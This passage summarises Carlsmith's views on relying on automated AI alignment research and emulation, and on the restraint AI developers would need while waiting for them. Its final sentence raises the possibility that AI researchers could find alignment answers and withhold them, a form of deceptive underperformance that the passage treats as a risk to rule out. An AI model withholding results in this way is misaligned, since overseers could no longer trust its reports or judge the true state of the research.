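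Carlsmith supports careful work on both kinds of enhanced labour but thinks it unwise to count on either. Even if advanced AI helped to develop emulation quickly, AI developers would still need to show some restraint while waiting for it.

He also points out that automated research can be useful even if it fails, because it can provide evidence about how hard the problem is. If AI researchers as good as the best people worked on alignment for the equivalent of a hundred thousand years and were still stuck on the same few questions, that would be much stronger evidence of an insight bottleneck than the few hundred researcher-years people have done so far. But before relying on that evidence, people would have to rule out that the AI researchers had found the answers and withheld them.
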